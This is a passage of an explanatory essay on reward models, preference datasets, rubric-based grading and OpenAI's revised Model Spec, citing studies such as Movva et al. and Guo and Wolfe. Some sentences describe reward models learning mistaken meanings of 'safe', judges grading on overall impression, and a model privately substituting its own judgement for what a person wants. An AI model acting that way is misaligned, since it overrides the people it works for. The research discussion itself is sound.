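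These reversals can happen while every attribute remains desirable. If one essay scores 1 for nutrition and 0 for economics and the other scores the opposite, moving the weight from nutrition to economics reverses the choice. ArmoRM's weights could shift in this way.

Models did worse on two further tests. In the first, Pitis and colleagues told them that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that obeyed would mostly choose the response that the dataset marks as worse. On Preference Bench, a dataset whose preferences GPT-4 generated, Llama 3 Instruct (8B) instead chose the response marked as better 86.5% of the time, almost as often as without the instruction (88.3%). In the second, they asked for nonsense, rated at random, which should have brought agreement down to 50%. Prometheus-2, a model trained to grade by stated criteria, still agreed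 with GPT-4's preferences 88% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did much better on the same data, agreeing 31% of the time in the first test and 49% in the second. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but this kind of test is still a good one, much like comparing a robot's rewards for "gently" and "roughly".

A single context, such as a description of a user, can be reused across many unrelated prompts. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each of those users would. Their trained model matched 80% of the choices when given the profile and 53% without it. With a profile inferred from 32 of the user's earlier choices, it matched 76%. However, a language model made these choices, not real users.

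### One attribute, opposite preferences

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for reversals in real choices. For each pair of responses in seven datasets, they subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They trained a network to represent each difference with about four active features out of 32, and a language model wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis". They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

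The descriptions differ between datasets, but some are similar enough to compare. LMArena is a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. HH-RLHF is an older collection of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM contains conversations about values and contested topics.

| Quality | Dataset where it helps | Dataset where it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Definite statements | Reddit: "definitive, unqualified answer", +8 points | PRISM: definitive opinions instead of neutrality, −8 |
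| Informality | Reddit: slang and colloquial language, +7 | PRISM: neutral and formal tone preferred, +9 |
| Refusing | HH-RLHF: going along with violent or illegal requests, −14 | LMArena: refusing the user's request, −31 |

For a stricter comparison, Movva and colleagues fixed the descriptions and had one language model apply them to 10,000 response pairs from each dataset. The effects of some attributes still changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it, which was the largest effect in that dataset. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations with responses designed to express different values.

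So the same described attribute can be wanted in one dataset and unwanted in another, which is the best evidence so far that desirability changes. This also matters for *UniARM*, which can't give humour a negative weight even though its training prompts come from HH-RLHF, where annotators marked flippant jokes down.

The cause of the reversals is less clear. The datasets differ in their participants, their topics and the source of the responses (Reddit's are written by people), so the kind of request may not be the cause. Differences in the range of responses can also produce a reversal. If everyone prefers a tone of 5 on a scale from formal to informal, they will choose the more informal response in a dataset that runs from 1 to 4 and the more formal one in a dataset that runs from 6 to 9. A straight-line fit would then give opposite preferences for the two datasets, even though everyone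 has the same taste. To rule this out, researchers could fit a curve instead, or compare only responses with the same level of informality in both datasets.

An attribute can also get a positive or negative weight by accident. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. A reward model could learn from this to penalise sustainability even in answers about how to insulate a house, where it is relevant.

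The meaning a reward model learns for "safe" depends heavily on the source of its data. A model trained on LMArena votes picked the right response in 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 examples that most clearly set a refusal against unsafe content, accuracy on those questions rose to 46.2%, and the other scores hardly changed. Developers often combine preference datasets to train one model, so the model gets contradictory evidence about the same attribute.

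People within a dataset also differ. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 48 percentage points, the strongest dislike in the data, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Fitting a separate coefficient for each annotator on this one attribute improved predictions slightly but reliably. Doing the same for political attributes would be riskier, because it could give people only the opinions they already hold.

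Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting were consistently preferred across datasets. According to *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in six widely used datasets. This supports using a small vocabulary, provided each dataset can have its own coefficients. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, and fitted one coefficient per attribute to each whole dataset, so their results can't show whether people want "concise" in code but not in advice, or whether a joke becomes welcome when someone asks for a limerick.

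### Criteria written for one request

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by writing a rubric, or checklist, of what a good answer to each prompt would contain. For a question about chest pain, "safe" might become "tells the user to call an ambulance", which would be a fault in an answer about a cold.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 and 262 physicians helped to create, contains 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 different criteria, nearly ten for each conversation. It also has 34 criteria that recur across conversations, on matters such as emergency referrals. Physicians judged where each of these shared criteria applied, and attached it to a conversation only when most of them agreed.

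Language models can write the criteria more cheaply than people can. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for each training prompt, guided by a reference answer. Training on these rubrics raised HealthBench scores by up to about 30% in relative terms over training on a judge's single overall rating. The rubrics also did better than a fixed list of generic criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), by Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues, reports gains of 4 and 6 points on two tests of following instructions and 3 points on a general chat test. Of the methods they compared, only theirs improved on all five benchmarks.

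*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics together with the judge that applies them. On a test of creative and practical writing, a field in which none of the compared models had trained, the pair scored 63.2, against 60.3 for an earlier rubric method and 59.8 for a strong reasoning judge. The researchers suggest that the rubrics capture criteria that transfer to new domains. However, the model may instead have become better at writing new criteria, without any particular criterion transferring. A designer could collect the criteria and reuse them as a shared vocabulary only if the first explanation is right, because under the second there would be no stable set to collect.

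OpenAI has compared general and specific criteria in its own tests. Its Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 test prompts covering 225 of its clauses, each prompt with a short rubric. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. A grader given only the word "helpful" might well reward three, but under the rubric only a single haiku complies.

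Guo and Wolfe found that giving the grader rubrics as well as the Model Spec made grading more accurate with little extra human work, although the Model Spec alone should be enough in theory. They don't say how much accuracy improved. Models helped to write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed each of them. This is manageable for 596 prompts but would be much harder for every request that a popular chatbot receives.

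A rubric also leaves out whatever its writer took for granted. For example, a haiku about tax law would satisfy the rubric above. Guo and Wolfe's grader receives the whole Model Spec along with the rubric, so it can still use the Spec to catch a response that satisfies the rubric but isn't what the rubric's writer intended.

### Whether judges keep criteria apart

All these methods need a judge that scores the quality it was asked about. ArmoRM's length correction suggests we can't assume this, since a score that measured only honesty would have no obvious reason to rise with verbosity. Xinyu Hu and colleagues tested this directly in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) by damaging texts in 18 ways, each aimed at particular qualities, and checking which scores fell. The language models they tested often lowered scores for qualities that the damage should not have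 affected.

If a judge model's scores for "clear", "correct" and "helpful" all follow its general impression of a response, the words will seem to transfer perfectly between tasks even if their meanings change, because all three scores measure that impression. Human evaluators have a related problem with names, since researchers have used "fluency" for as many as 15 different things. Better definitions would help human evaluators, but may not be enough for a judge model that reads the definition and still grades on its overall impression.

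A general impression of the answer should have less influence when graders are asked a narrow question, such as "Does the answer tell the user to call an ambulance?" This may be part of why rubrics work.

### Values in place of rules

Written principles have to cover requests that nobody foresaw, and readers can disagree about what the principles require. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading models requests that set two legitimate principles against each other. The models' behaviour diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. High divergence was a good predictor of faults in the written specification, including contradictory or ambiguous principles. But models from different companies also diverge because each company trains its models towards its own aims, so divergence helps find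 clauses that need attention but doesn't measure ambiguity on its own.

OpenAI's latest revision of its Model Spec relies less on detailed rules. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises the guidance around five values (faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and says models need good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models don't yet fully live up to the Spec.

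The revision fits the preference data rather well on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision retires most of the detailed guidance on style, which is now supposed to adapt to what people prefer. Formatting was also the attribute on which Movva's annotators differed most. On contested questions, however, the objective approach remains the default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like to hear.

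"Care" is more troublesome because it covers three different quantities: attention to the circumstances of those affected, respect for social and professional norms, and work that people can rely on. A program can be reliable and still take no account of the people whose data it handles. The ambiguity comes from ordinary usage, where "carefully" means something different for a surgeon, a proofreader and somebody leaving a door unlocked. A grader asked for one score for care would have to decide how much each part counts in each request. The grader's weights would be hidden, whereas ArmoRM sets them explicitly for each prompt.

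Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach anything about difficult cases. This is a serious criticism of a document that depends on judgement. If all five values recommend the same answer in every example of "minimise harm", a model could learn any of the five from those examples. The robot that learned "turn left" under the name "safer" was trained on examples with the same defect. Examples in which exactly two values disagree would be more informative, and Zhang's method produces many of them.

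Rubrics can't fully replace general values, because a rubric exists only for a request that a person or model has already considered, and whoever writes it needs reasons for choosing its criteria. When a request is new, the five values at least supply those reasons. They are also short enough for the public to read and dispute, unlike a list of 48,562 criteria.

A value can be too general to be useful. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which it doesn't want its models to pursue on their own initiative. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Otherwise they would have to decide which instructions to obey according to somebody's view of what is good for society. The mission statement at the start of the document helps to resolve ambiguities in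 the rest, but has no further authority over particular requests. The revised Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, describes the same danger on a smaller scale. A model that reads instructions only literally is of little use in cases nobody anticipated, but one that privately decides what a person "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

Developers would probably do best to keep the values few and general, derive specific criteria from them for each kind of request, and score responses against those criteria. They would then need to know which values a model can apply unaided. Guo and Wolfe mention that comparing the grader's verdicts with and without the rubric would show this. If the verdicts match, the general wording was enough; otherwise, either the clause or the grader's reading of it needs work. Sorting the differences by kind of request would show whether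 a word like "care" fails everywhere or only in, say, medical questions. However, 596 prompts for 225 clauses is fewer than three per clause on average, so such a study would need a much larger set.
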